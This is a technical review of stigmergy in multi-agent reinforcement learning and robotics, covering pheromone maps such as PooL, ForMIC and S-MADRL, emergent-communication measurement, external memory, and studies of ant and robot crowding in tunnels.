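### A shared map of action values

SIRL's deposit rule requires someone to define what counts as a good place. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) objected in *Pool* that such a rule fits only the environment it was written for. In their algorithm, PooL, agents deposit their own learned action values.

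PooL uses deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the values that Q-learning keeps in a table. At each step, every agent estimates the value of each of its possible actions, then standardises these estimates by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. If an agent rates left, stay and right at 2, 4 and 6, the average is 4 and the standard deviation is 1.63, so it deposits pheromone values of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Standardising is necessary because the range of the estimates changes during training.

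The virtual map is much coarser than the world, with only 8 by 8 cells in most of the tests. Each cell stores one number per action, and the update is

$$M \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,M + \beta\,\bar{P}$$

where *M* is the stored number and *P̄* is the average deposit of the agents now in that cell. Cao and colleagues call β the evaporation coefficient, so it is the share lost, and the new average makes up the same share. Say a second agent in the cell rates the three actions at 10, 10 and 13, and deposits −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41. If the cell was empty and β is 0.5, it now contains −0.48, −0.18 and 0.66. An agent that reads the cell can tell that agents there favour going right.

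Each agent reads a patch of three by three map cells centred on its own cell, and a small network turns the patch into an extra input. This gives the agent a much wider view. In the largest test, the world is 200 by 200 squares and the map is 10 by 10 cells, so the patch covers 60 by 60 squares, compared with 7 by 7 for the agent's own view.

An ant trail gets stronger as more ants use it, but a PooL cell stores the average of what agents deposit, so a hundred agents that deposit the same value leave the same trace as one. Traffic therefore can't cause lock-in as directly as it does in the double-bridge experiment with ants.

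Averaging also loses information. If some agents in a cell stand to the left of a food pile and others to the right, their preferences for moving right and left will largely cancel. Standardising loses information too, because an agent that rates its actions at 102, 104 and 106 deposits the same numbers as one that rates them at 2, 4 and 6. The map therefore records which action looks best in a place, but not how good the place is. In Panait and Luke's foraging model, the pheromone is instead the value of the place.

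Cao and colleagues first tried the idea in a small maze with food and holes, using table-based Q-learning. An agent left the maze if it found the food or fell into a hole. Without pheromone, the agents scored better at the start, but most learned to fall into holes. When they blended their estimates with the pheromone, more than half found the food.

The main tests used six environments with large groups. In Battle, 80 trained agents fight 100 opponents, and Battlefield adds obstacles. In Tiger-Deer, 101 deer learn to avoid 20 tigers, and in Pursuit, 100 agents learn to avoid 25 slower, larger agents. Combined Arms puts two kinds of fighter on the same team, and in Gather, 495 agents collect food. Cao and colleagues trained the opponents beforehand with deep Q-learning.

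The experiments compared PooL with three other learners. In plain deep Q-learning, each agent uses only its own view. In mean-field Q-learning, an agent also receives the average action of other agents. DGN treats agents as points in a network and passes information between neighbours. Each score is the average total reward earned by the best version of that learner from training.

| Task | Deep Q-learning | Mean-field | DGN | PooL |
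|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle | 128.7 | 124.7 | 111.2 | 148.5 |
| Battlefield | 43.7 | 39.8 | 55.9 | 66.6 |
| Tiger-Deer | −1.84 | −1.29 | −1.21 | −0.77 |
| Pursuit | −18.8 | −17.6 | −18.5 | −13.5 |
| Combined Arms, close fighters | 2.00 | 3.14 | – | 4.21 |
| Combined Arms, ranged fighters | 3.65 | 4.21 | – | 3.90 |
| Gather | 3.33 | 9.57 | – | 22.0 |

PooL's clearest result was in Gather, where it scored more than twice as high as the next method. Its lead in Pursuit is uncertain because scores varied widely between evaluations, by about 5 points either way for both PooL and deep Q-learning. PooL showed no clear advantage in Combined Arms, which Cao and colleagues attribute to having two kinds of agent on one team. That makes sense, because the best action for a ranged fighter may be a bad one for a close fighter in the same cell.

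In Battle, Cao and colleagues also gave plain deep Q-learning the density of agents across the whole world as an extra input, and it then did about as well as PooL. They take this as a sign that PooL's agents can work out the overall situation from local pheromone. It may also mean that the agents mostly use the pheromone map to find out where the others are, in which case the action values themselves matter less. Mean-field learners, which averaged the actions of nearby agents over an area about as large as PooL's patch, still did worse than PooL in Battle.

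Cao and colleagues also varied β from 0.1 to 0.9 and found almost the same final reward throughout, with slightly slower learning at the extremes. At β = 0.9, a cell keeps only a tenth of its old contents at each step, so only 1% remains after two steps. Since agents did about as well with this short memory as with a long one, PooL seems to work in Battle mainly as a way for nearby agents to share their present opinions, and hardly at all as a record of the past. Cao and colleagues did not test β = 1, which would erase the old map at every step. If the score stayed the same at that setting, the lasting trace would have contributed nothing.

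The map must be stored outside the agents during both training and deployment, and every agent writes to it and reads from it at every step. It is small, though, and the computation needed to update it depends on the number of cells, not the number of agents. The designer chooses the map size, the patch size and β, but does not have to specify what makes a place good.

### Four pheromones and one learned skill

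A vehicle that has to push boxes into holes before it can reach its goal needs more than one kind of information. *Scalable, Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Methods Inspired by Stigmergy and Ant Colonies* (Nguyen, 2021) uses four pheromones for this task. The vehicles move between fixed locations, and each can change the pheromones only at its current location.

- The distance pheromone guides vehicles to the goal. A location starts with a guess from its straight-line distance, which vehicles replace with the true path length as they learn it from neighbouring locations. In Nguyen's example, the starting point is 5 units from the goal in a straight line and 7 by road. With a maximum of 10, its pheromone is first 10 − 5 = 5, then 10 − 7 = 3.
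- The hole pheromone leads to holes that a vehicle cannot detect from where it is, and weakens exponentially with distance.
- The box pheromone scores each pairing of a box with a hole. When a vehicle claims a box for a hole, the score shrinks by a fixed factor, and every later crossing of the filled hole reverses one such reduction. If the factor is one half, a score of 1 drops to 0.5, returns to 1 after one crossing and reaches 2 after two. A box in a useless hole never recovers.
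- The exploration pheromone rises by 1 at each visit, and vehicles that are exploring head for places with less of it. It works like a mild repellent that keeps them from crowding together.

The box pheromone addresses credit assignment. A vehicle that fills a hole gets no immediate signal of whether the work was useful. Vehicles that later cross the filled hole provide that signal, without needing to know which vehicle filled it.

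Nguyen trained a single simulated vehicle to push a box over flat ground, up a slope and into a hole by choosing among eight ready-made controls, such as "approach the box" and "push left". A hand-written policy reads the pheromones and calls on this skill when a vehicle has to move a box. Because the vehicle trained alone, other vehicles could not make its environment non-stationary during training, but the vehicles also learned nothing about pheromone.

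The skill was reliable in training but behaved unpredictably in the larger system, where a vehicle may have to push a box through several locations in a row, so each push starts wherever the last one ended. Nguyen also warns that the pheromone rules are simple, limit performance and may not carry over to other tasks. The experiment is therefore better evidence about combining learned skills than about learning from traces.

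This work proposes storing the pheromone map on radio-frequency tags on the ground, one per location, so that the vehicles would not need a link to a central computer. Neither SIRL nor PooL has an equivalent.

### Spreading out instead of gathering

Work from 2025 makes more use of pheromone to keep agents apart. Sanghvi's doctoral thesis, *Pheromone-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2025), applied it to connected self-driving vehicles in simulated traffic. In Sanghvi's method, PERL, pheromone can enter through the observation or the reward, and it can also adjust the policy's chosen action or the random variation the policy uses to explore.

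The reward encourages vehicles to keep local pheromone levels even, and an even level means that traffic has spread out. On ant trails, by contrast, a difference between two branches tends to grow. Pheromone also passes from each zone to the one behind it, so drivers further back can respond to a blockage before they reach it.

Sanghvi compared PERL with two sets of fixed driving rules and with reinforcement learners that did not communicate. At intersections, PERL cut the time for all vehicles to finish by at least 13% and the average wait by at least 24%. On a highway with changing blockages, traffic recovered at least 18% faster. PERL also tended to reach an even distribution of pheromone about 20% sooner, but it is rewarded for this, so the travel times are better evidence. The learners without communication presumably had a different reward. If so, this comparison, like the one in SIRL,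 does not separate the effect of the pheromone inputs from that of the reward. A run with PERL's reward but no pheromone as an input would help to separate them.

In *PILOC* (2025), agents search unknown ground for moving targets. Each agent adds pheromone wherever it is, and the amount depends on how long it stays and how often agents visit. The agent's policy network receives the pheromone in a square window around the agent, along with maps of obstacles and explored ground. *PILOC* calls this mechanism inverse guidance because the pheromone steers agents away from well-searched places, much like Nguyen's exploration pheromone.

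The pheromone decays and cannot exceed a ceiling. Together these settings limit how long a searched cell repels agents, which matters when the target moves. Suppose the ceiling is 10 units and a cell loses a tenth of its pheromone at each step. However long agents have searched a cell, its pheromone falls below 1 unit within 22 steps of the last visit. Without the ceiling, a heavily searched cell would repel agents for much longer, and a target that moved in after they left could stay there undetected.

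## Learning to lay and to follow trails at the same time

An agent learning to read a pheromone map usually reads marks left by other agents that are still learning, which creates a circular dependency. A trail is useful only if the agents that laid it moved sensibly, and untrained agents wander. An agent that follows their trails gains nothing, so it learns to ignore trails and may keep ignoring them after they become useful.

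A small example shows why neither side can easily start. A scout sees which of two doors has food behind it and marks one door. A follower sees only the mark. Let *p* be the probability that the scout marks the right door, and *q* the probability that the follower goes to the marked door instead of the other one. The follower finds the food with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

Two beginners have *p* = *q* = 0.5 and succeed half the time. They still succeed half the time if the follower starts to obey every mark while the scout marks at random, or if the scout marks perfectly while the follower chooses at random. Raising *q* by 0.1 improves the success rate by 0.1 × (2*p* − 1), which is zero at *p* = 0.5, two percentage points at *p* = 0.6 and ten at *p* = 1. Both agents must therefore drift in the same direction by chance before either gets any feedback, and that feedback is weak at first.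 Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, call the equivalent difficulty with messages a joint exploration problem.

### Foraging with automatic trails

Shaw, Wenzel and colleagues (2020) faced this problem in *ForMIC*, which trains simulated robots to forage. The robots move on a grid with a nest in the middle and randomly placed food sources and obstacles. Each robot sees the 11 by 11 squares around it, including any pheromone there, and its neural network keeps some memory of earlier steps. The robot earns 10 points for collecting food and another 10 for delivering it, and loses 0.05 points per step. Pheromone is an input but never part of the reward, so the comparison between robots with and without it is cleaner than the one in SIRL.

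The robots do not decide when to mark. A robot carrying food automatically leaves pheromone in each square it enters, and the amount depends on *n*, the number of steps since it finished harvesting:

$$\text{deposit} = 0.97^{\,n}$$

Every square then keeps 99% of its pheromone at each step. A square that the robot marks 10 steps after harvesting gets 0.97¹⁰ = 0.74, and 50 steps later it holds 0.74 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.45. The table shows the whole trail 60 steps after the harvest.

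| Steps between harvest and mark | Amount laid | Amount left 60 steps after harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (at the food) | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 60 (the robot's present square) | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The trail is strongest at the food, even though the mark there is the oldest, because each deposit is 3% smaller than the last while existing marks fade by only 1% a step. If the rates were equal, the trail would be equally strong along its whole length. The shrinking deposits also limit the damage from a lost robot, whose marks get fainter the longer it wanders.

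When several robots mark the same square, only the strongest mark counts. As in PooL, marks don't accumulate, so a trail from food 20 steps away has a strength of at most 0.54 at the nest, and one from food 60 steps away at most 0.16, however many robots use it.

### Three training aids

Robots that started from scratch often ended up ignoring the pheromone, so Shaw and colleagues changed the training in three ways.

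They began with ready-made trails. For the first 5,000 training episodes, a straight trail led from every food source to the nest, with the gradient a competent robot would have left, and the robots' own marks had no strength. Over the next 5,000 episodes, the ready-made trails faded steadily to nothing while the robots' own trails rose to full strength. Training then continued to about episode 24,000 with only the robots' trails. In the door example, this is like starting with a perfect scout, so that the follower gets the full benefit of obeying marks, and bringing in the real scout once the follower has learned to obey them.

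During training, Shaw and colleagues also barred loaded robots from stepping further from the nest, measured in a straight line, unless they had no other move. If a robot chose a forbidden move, the program replaced it with a random permitted one. Early trails therefore led roughly towards the nest, even though the robots had not yet learned the way. Measuring distance along the actual shortest path, which should work better around obstacles, made training slow and unstable. They suspect this was because small changes outside a robot's view could suddenly alter which moves were allowed.

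The last aid was a larger team. With only a few robots, the food nearest the nest can keep them all busy, so they don't need long trails. Larger teams crowd those sources and have to look further away, but every additional learner needs computer memory. Shaw and colleagues trained eight learners alongside 8 to 40 other robots, which acted on the current policy without contributing to its training. In teams of 32, a policy from eight learners and 24 non-learners did about as well as one from 32 learners (102% and 105% of the standard method, with wide spreads) and needed about half the memory. The benefit apparently comes from the size of the team rather than the number of learners.

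### Removing one part at a time

Shaw and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by training versions that each left out one part. They ran these versions in a larger world with 16 to 128 robots, with and without obstacles, and scored them relative to the full method.

| Version | Relative performance | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| No pheromone in training or testing | 82.8% | ± 10.0 |
| No ready-made trails | 75.9% | ± 7.0 |
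| No non-learning robots | 72.6% | ± 12.9 |
| Pheromone in training, none in testing | 65.9% | ± 8.7 |
| No restriction on moves | 6.3% | ± 2.0 |

Pheromone improved foraging, but the robots managed most of the task without it. Cutting their view to 5 by 5 squares reduced performance more than removing pheromone did, leaving them at 59.6% of the standard method's performance.

An unreliable trail may be worse than none. Robots that trained with pheromone but without the ready-made trails scored about 7 points lower than robots that never had pheromone. If they had learned to ignore the trails, the two groups should have scored about the same. Perhaps the misleading early trails taught them habits they never fully lost. However, the spreads overlap, and because training a model took almost five days, Shaw and colleagues may have trained each version only once, in which case the 7-point gap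 could be luck.

Trails alone cannot explain the 6.3% for unrestricted moves, since robots with no pheromone at all did thirteen times better. Without the restriction, the robots barely learned to forage. The figure also reflects two changes at once, because the same filter removed both moves away from the nest and impossible moves, such as walking into an occupied square. Still, the restriction gave the robots the direction of home, which the designers already knew, so the robots did not solve the circular dependency unaided.

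Shaw and colleagues changed the pheromone without retraining the robots. They tried trails with no gradient, trails with a little noise, and trails in which every deposit was a random amount between 0.2 and 1. Surprisingly, performance did not suffer, so they conclude that the presence of pheromone matters much more than the amount. The random deposits destroyed the gradient, but they also made the far end of a long trail easier to detect, because a normal deposit falls below 0.2 after 53 steps. Even so, the robots seem to use a trail as a path, and they can work out the direction from their own recent memory. Perna's ants steer by the difference in pheromone between left and right, which remains even when the trail's strength varies randomly along its length.

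Internal memory may explain much of the rest of the robots' performance. Some tests removed all the pheromone three times per episode, and each time the robots could neither lay nor see any for 100 steps. This made little difference in open worlds with inexhaustible food, where the robots nearly matched a central planner that knew where everything was. The removals hurt more where food ran out and the robots had to find new sources. As with black garden ants, which follow their own memory on a familiar route, a shared trail is most useful to agents that don't yet know where to go.

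### Signalling and listening

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) defines both sides of this circular problem for message channels. Positive signalling means sending messages that depend statistically on what the sender observes or does. Positive listening means that some message changes the receiver's behaviour, compared with a blank message. Shaw's deposit rule guarantees positive signalling, because only a robot with food leaves a mark, but the robots have to learn positive listening.

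Lowe and colleagues found that agents can signal even when no other agent is listening. They had pairs of agents play games in which both saw the table of payoffs, exchanged messages without penalty and then acted at the same time. The payoffs changed every round, so knowing the partner's intention could have helped. They measured signalling by the mutual information between an agent's message and its next action, which is zero when the two are unrelated. In the smallest game it was 0.20. A message that matched the action four times in five would score about 0.19 if there were two messages and two equally common actions.

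The messages had almost no effect, however. In 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest, changing the message barely changed the partner's action, if at all. When Lowe and colleagues replaced every message with a random one throughout training, the agents' own messages still tracked their actions just as closely (0.198). The correlation arose because one neural network produced both the message and the action, and it fell to 0.03 when each had its own network. The messages also added little to what an agent could work out from the payoffs. A pattern in the traces agents leave is therefore weak evidence of coordination by itself.

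Blanking the channel after training and checking whether performance drops is the obvious test for listening, but Lowe and colleagues warn that it can mislead, because a neural network may fail on an unfamiliar input even if the channel never carried useful information. Blanking the pheromone lowered the foraging robots' performance by 34 points, but robots that had trained without pheromone were only 17 points behind those that trained with it and still had it. So only about half of the loss measures how much pheromone helped the team, and the rest reflects the robots' dependence on an input that was suddenly removed.

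A blank map can also affect behavior, because a robot trained with pheromone plausibly takes empty ground to mean that nobody has brought food this way. The robots had seen an empty map at the start of every late training episode, but never one that stayed empty while loaded robots walked past. A better test would show each robot the trails from a different episode. The map would then look normal but point to the wrong places, and a drop in performance would show that the robots had been using the information in it. Randomizing the deposit amounts removes only part of that information, because the trail still runs from the food to the nest.

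Training can also encourage signalling and listening directly. Eccles and colleagues added biases towards positive signalling and positive listening, and their agents then did better in both a one-step task and a longer one. *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (2023) builds on this work and describes the listening bias as an incentive to act differently after different messages. For the follower at the doors, this incentive would push *q* away from 0.5 in either direction. The scout would then gain from marking consistently, even if the mark came to mean "not this door". Ready-made trails similarly help with listening, while the restriction on moves improves the signals.

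The definition of listening has loosened since 2019. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) counts an agent as listening if it actively processes a message, even if it then disregards it. A blanking test could not detect this kind of listening, because removing the message would not change the agent's behaviour, so the older definition is more useful for trails.

### Marks an agent leaves for itself

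Shaw's robots learn to walk and to read trails, but they do not learn when to deposit pheromone. Automatic deposits are still common in recent work. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025), the pheromone map changes whenever an agent moves. In *Ant swarm functional control via stigmergic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2026), 30 learning agents steer a swarm of simulated ants by their movements and release a fixed amount of pheromone. The other ants respond to trails by a fixed rule from the start, which removes half of the circular dependency between laying and following trails. The PooL agents of Cao and colleagues fall between automatic and learned deposits, because what they deposit comes from their learned values but they cannot choose to deposit nothing.

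Marking as a learned action predates all of these. In *Learning Policies with External Memory* (1999), Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling gave a single agent one bit of external memory and actions to set and clear it. The agent chose its actions using only what it currently saw, including the bit. They called this stigmergy because the agent responds to its own earlier marks.

In their main test, a cart drives from an unloading point to a loading point and back. It cannot sense whether it is loaded, so the places in between look the same in both directions, and no fixed response to what it sees is right for both trips. The cart solves this by driving right while the bit is 1, clearing the bit at the loading point, and driving left while it is 0. The circular dependency also exists here, within one agent, because the bit is useless until the cart writes and reads it by the same convention.

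Peshkin and colleagues compared two learning algorithms over 50 runs of 1,000 trials. Both usually found the best solution for a row of five places, though some runs reached it and then lost it again. They then added a second loading point where the cart received a punishment. One algorithm, SARSA, assigned blame to all the choices that led to the punishment, and it failed to settle on a good policy. The other, a version of VAPS, came close to the best policy. It assigns more blame to more unusual choices, so a turn that the cart takes 10% of the time gets 0.9 units of blame, and a move that it makes 90% of the time gets 0.1. This rule is related to the gradient update that Meuleau and Dorigo later used for their ants.

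The success did not extend to harder tasks. In *The act of remembering*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) tested agents in a small world where a force pulls them down until they press a button. The agents cannot sense the force, so they need to remember whether they have pressed the button. When the agents had one bit of memory that they could write to freely, neither of the two standard learning methods tested could solve the task consistently.

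They trace part of the trouble to false records. Suppose an agent rates its prospects at 0.8 when the bit records the force as off and at 0.4 when it records the force as on. At the start, the agent can write "off" without touching the button. It then seems to have moved from a situation worth 0.4 to one worth 0.8, so the Q-learning update raises the value of writing "off". When the agent fails to reach its reward, the estimate for "off" falls, and this makes learning unstable. The other problem is the number of actions, which eight bits multiply by 256 if every move comes with a choice of memory setting.

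Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore limited what an agent could write. It could only choose whether to store its current observation, so it could leave out events but could not record ones that had not happened. This worked better than both the free bit and a memory that always stored the latest observation, and it usually needed less experience than a standard network with internal memory. The automatic deposit rule for foraging robots also prevents false records, because a robot without food cannot lay a food trail. Robots that chose their marks freely could lay false trails.

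An agent may also benefit from marks it never chose to make. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, trained agents to find a goal on a 13 by 13 grid where the squares differed only by faint patterns of noise. Some agents could see a path drawn along the shortest route. Linear learners with 16 weights per action did better with this path than learners with 64 weights did without it. Martin and colleagues interpret the saving in weights as memory that the environment supplies.

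In a harder version, Martin and colleagues had each agent leave a path simply by walking, and the path gradually faded. Total reward rose at nearly every network size, but only the 256-weight agent passed their statistical test for replacing internal memory, with weaker evidence at 400. The trails helped even though the agents laying them started out unskilled, probably because a mark meaning "I was here recently" is accurate from the first step, whereas the accuracy of a trail meant to lead home depends on how well the agent can find the way. In another experiment, even a fixed random path helped some learners, perhaps by serving as a landmark. One standard deep learning method, which learns repeatedly from stored experience, could not handle the changing path. They leave open whether agents could learn to make such marks on purpose.

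### Marks for others

When one agent leaves a mark for another to read, it has to learn that marking helped the other agent. Aras, Dutech and Charpillet (2004), in *Stigmergy in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, noted that researchers had paid little attention to memory shared by several learners. They proposed that an agent in a good place learn to send others a "beep" with no content, which each receiver adds to its own reward. The rule also rewards the sender, to give it a reason to beep. Because a beep disappears as soon as the other agent hears it, the method is closer to ordinary messaging than to pheromone.

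In *Improving Coordination in Small-Scale Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning through Memory-driven Communication* (2019), agents learn both to read from and to write to a lasting shared memory of fixed size. Before acting, each agent reads what the others left, then writes an update based on the memory's current contents and its own observation. Unlike the pheromone in a grid square, this memory has no location, so an agent can read it from anywhere.

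Evolution offers a way round the circular dependency because it can change the marking and the reading together. Jimenez-Romero, Yegenoglu and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent communication enhances foraging behaviour in evolved swarms*, used a genetic algorithm to adjust the neural networks that controlled simulated ants. In each generation they compared 32 networks, each controlling a colony of 15 identical ants. The network's design did not link food to pheromone, but the ants evolved to release it near food and near the nest. If a mutation makes an ant mark food more often and approach marks more readily, all 15 ants change at once, and the colony's score reflects both changes. For the doors, this would be like raising *p* and *q* in one step. A reinforcement learner that adjusts one agent's action at a time lacks this advantage.

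Colonies that evolved pheromone communication foraged better than those that did not. Since these colonies had different networks, the ones without communication may have been worse in other ways too. Removing the pheromone from a successful colony and then evolving it further would give a fairer estimate of how much the pheromone helped.

Agents need more than the choice to mark, even when they already understand what pheromone is for. In *Multi-Agent Systems Powered by Large Language Models* (2025), a language model controls each simulated ant and decides at every step whether to drop pheromone. The initial prompt told the ants to mark the path to food but gave only general instructions. The ants often failed to follow the scent, sometimes walked away from the stronger side, and never foraged in an organised way. The experimenters concluded that the prompt needed clearer rules for releasing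 and following pheromone. These ants did not learn from reward, so any improvement had to come from the people who wrote the prompt.

The latest approach avoids joint learning. *Leave It Better Than Found* (Gomez Andreu, Amir and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that use the same space one after the other. In its example, a cleaning robot has to move a table to clean under it, and a second robot, which cannot move tables, must then cross the room. The table's position is the trace, so this is sematectonic stigmergy.

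The second robot has already learned its task alone and has a value function, an estimate of the reward it can expect from each state of the room. It sends this function to the cleaner once. The cleaner then plans its moves to maximise

$$\text{own return} + \alpha\,(1-\beta)\times\text{the follower's value}$$

with both quantities on a common scale. The weight α sets how much the follower's interests count. The factor β runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the planned room becomes less like those in the follower's training, where its estimates are unreliable.

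Suppose α is 1. Leaving the table in the doorway is worth 1.0 to the cleaner and 0.1 to the follower, for a total of 1.1. Pushing it to the wall is worth 0.9 and 0.8, for a total of 1.7, so the cleaner pushes it to the wall. If the follower had never trained in a room arranged that way and β were 0.9, the total for pushing it would drop to 0.98, and the cleaner would leave the table in the doorway.

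Across five simulated scenarios and a test on real robots, the follower succeeded 27.9 percentage points more often on average when the leader took it into account than when the leader ignored it, and 48.5 points more often in the most constrained case. The circular dependency does not arise, because the follower's policy is complete before the robots meet and the leader does not have to discover by trial and error which traces are useful. However, the method requires a direct message before the work begins, expressed in a description of the room that both robots share.

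## Crowded tunnels and real robots

A robot that moves a table out of a doorway makes room for the next one, but robots in a narrow tunnel mostly get in each other's way. Beyond a certain number, each extra robot slows the team down. Ants face the same problem when they dig nests, and they solve it partly by having many workers do very little.

### Ants that stay out of the way

Aguilar, Monaenkova and colleagues (2018), in *Collective clog control*, filmed groups of about 30 fire ants (*Solenopsis invicta*) digging into wet glass particles for 48 hours. The tunnels were about one body length across, which leaves room for roughly two ants side by side. The experimenters painted the ants' abdomens to count each ant's visits to the digging face. Depending on soil moisture, 22% or 31% of the ants never went there.

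The other ants shared the work very unequally. Aguilar and colleagues measured a Gini coefficient of about 0.75, on a scale where 0 means every ant does the same amount and 1 means a single ant does everything. You would get the same value if a quarter of the ants did all the work in equal shares. When the experimenters removed the busiest diggers, the remaining ants dug more and the coefficient stayed about the same, so how much an ant digs seems to depend on how much the others dig.

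In the first three hours, ants also abandoned 18% to 26% of trips without a pellet, often because other ants were crowding the tunnel face.

Aguilar and colleagues simulated 30 ants in a tunnel two ants wide to find out whether idleness helps. They used a genetic algorithm to search for the entry probabilities, one per ant, that produced the longest tunnel. It converged on an unequal division of work close to that of the real ants, even when it started from equal shares. The division of work mattered less in wider tunnels.

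A simpler model explains why. In a tunnel one ant wide, only the first ant can reach the digging face. Any ant that follows meets the first on its way out and has to turn round, which delays the first ant. Digging is fastest with one ant in the tunnel for each body width, so a tunnel two ants wide has work for about two ants at a time, whatever the colony's size.

Ants could divide the work this way without relying on any trace left in the environment. In one version of the model, each ant entered the tunnel less often if it had repeatedly turned back without digging, and the group soon divided its work as unequally as real ants do. Another hypothesis is that workers sense the density of ants in the nest. *Colony demographics shape nest construction in Camponotus fellah ants* (2026) considers this plausible for small groups in simple nests, but less plausible where ants gather in particular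 chambers.

Aguilar and colleagues then tried the ants' habits on real robots, which dug clumps of magnetic plastic balls from the end of a tunnel three robots wide. When every robot went straight back in after each delivery, three robots could clear their jams, but four formed clusters that blocked the whole width. Jams became rarer when the robots had unequal entry probabilities, copied from the ants, and shorter when a robot turned back if it had not reached the digging site within a set time. Either change alone let four robots dig faster. The robots were clumsier than ants, though, and dug fastest with fewer than one of them in the tunnel on average.

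### Learning to wait at home

In these experiments, a person chose the rule that kept robots out of the tunnel. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Aina and Ha (2025) had simulated robots learn when to enter. The robots move on a grid and carry pellets from a source, through a narrow tunnel, to a home area. The method, stigmergic multi-agent deep reinforcement learning (S-MADRL), gives each robot its own deep Q-learning network. The network receives the pheromone in neighbouring cells and eight numbers about the robot itself, such as its position and its number of collisions.

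After weighting, a robot earns 0.5 for each step towards its current goal, 10 for picking up a pellet and 20 for delivering it. Every robot receives the pickup and delivery rewards. A robot loses 0.4 for colliding with another, but only if it isn't carrying a pellet. The designers had therefore already built a traffic rule into the reward, by giving empty robots a reason to give way.

The robots write to a virtual map as they move. One entry in each cell records how busy the cell has been:

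$$\rho_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,\rho_t + \beta$$

α is the share lost at each step and β is the amount added. The formula makes sense only if β applies where a robot is present, since otherwise every cell would end up at the same level. Suppose α is 0.1 and β is 1. A cell that starts at 0 and stays occupied rises to 1, 1.9 and 2.71 in the first three steps, and eventually levels off at β/α = 10, where each step's loss equals the addition. Once the robot leaves, the value falls by more than half within seven steps. A high value therefore means that robots have used the cell a lot and recently.

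Other entries record what a robot in the cell was doing, including its stage of the task, its last move, and whether it was carrying a pellet. They work more like a status board than a scent trail. A robot at the tunnel mouth that reads "loaded, heading home" in the next cell has a good reason to wait, but the same entry would mislead it a minute later. The map also stores the tunnel's density, which is the number of robots inside divided by the tunnel's length.

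For larger teams, Aina and Ha trained the robots in sequence. They first trained two together, then froze those policies. A third robot learned from scratch alongside them, then a fourth, and so on up to eight. Each new robot's teammates no longer changed, which removed non-stationarity from its training. But the earlier robots could not learn to make room for the later ones, so each new robot had to adapt to the existing traffic.

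Under these rules, a robot can earn more by staying at home when the tunnel is already full. Suppose walking to the source takes 20 steps, for which the robot would earn 10. If its presence meant the team moved one fewer pellet, it would lose 30, because it shares the reward for every pickup and delivery. In a group of three, all the robots carried equal numbers of pellets, but in a group of five, two rested while the others worked. A robot that rests outside a crowded tunnel helps the team, unlike the idle tenth robot in the load-carrying example.

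### How much the trail contributes

Aina and Ha compared S-MADRL with six other learning methods by the number of pellets a team delivered in an episode. The table shows two of the six. The independent learners use deep Q-learning without a map. MAPPO is a standard method that uses information from all the robots during training.

| Robots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
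| S-MADRL | 46 | 87 | 102 | 115 | 114 | 105 | 109 | 110 |
| S-MADRL, per robot | 46 | 44 | 34 | 29 | 23 | 18 | 16 | 14 |
| Independent learners | 43 | 63 | 99 | 73 | 79 | 43 | 32 | 35 |
| MAPPO | 43 | 99 | 92 | 57 | 21 | 22 | 3 | 2 |

S-MADRL clearly performs best with four or more robots. With two robots MAPPO is ahead, 99 to 87, and with three the independent learners almost match S-MADRL. Aina and Ha write elsewhere that the methods without pheromone could not cope with three or more robots, which is hard to reconcile with 99 deliveries.

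S-MADRL's output stops growing at four robots, and eight robots deliver slightly less than four. "Scaling" here therefore means that output doesn't collapse as the team grows. This is useful if a robot may break down and another can take its place, though Aina and Ha don't test this. With eight robots, S-MADRL beats the independent learners by 110 to 35, but switching off five of the independent learners would raise their output to 99. Most of S-MADRL's advantage at eight robots therefore comes from having learned to keep surplus robots out of the way.

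The tunnel density may explain much of that skill. Aina and Ha call it a key driver, because a robot at home can use it to decide whether to go in. But measuring it means counting every robot in the tunnel, which a robot that sees only neighbouring cells could not do. Giving the independent learners the tunnel density, but not the rest of the map, would show how much the traces add.

Another difference is that Aina and Ha trained their robots in sequence. They describe this only for their own method, so the other learners probably trained all their robots at once. In a separate comparison with up to five robots, robots that had the map but trained together did well in teams of three and four but still got stuck in teams of five. Training in sequence fixed this. Aina and Ha did not include robots that trained in sequence without the map, so for five or more robots the results cannot separate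 the effect of the trail from that of the training. The evidence for the trail is clearer at three and four robots, where adding the map improved a team that otherwise had the same reward and training.

### When marks cover everything

Crowding can also make the marks useless. Hunt, Jones and Hauert (2019), in *Testing the limits of pheromone stigmergy in high-density robot swarms*, studied a repellent trail that should help robots spread out. They used up to 324 Kilobots, simple robots 33 millimetres wide, in a six-square-metre arena. A webcam located the robots twice a second, and a projector drew a circle of blue light just behind each one. A robot that sensed blue at the end of a move turned at random and drove on for a short distance. Otherwise it followed an ordinary random walk.

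In small swarms, the repellent can save robots from searching the same ground twice. As the swarm grew, robots that responded to the light lost their advantage over random walkers that ignored it, and then the random walkers covered more ground.

Each mark lasted about 140 seconds. About 7,000 robot-sized circles would cover the arena, so 324 robots could turn the whole floor blue by making only 22 separate marks each in that time, while 64 robots would need to make 110 each. Once nearly all the floor is blue, the robots can no longer use the light to find unexplored ground, and they keep making evasive turns for no benefit. Hunt and colleagues conclude that designers can't assume a stigmergic rule will work at every swarm size.

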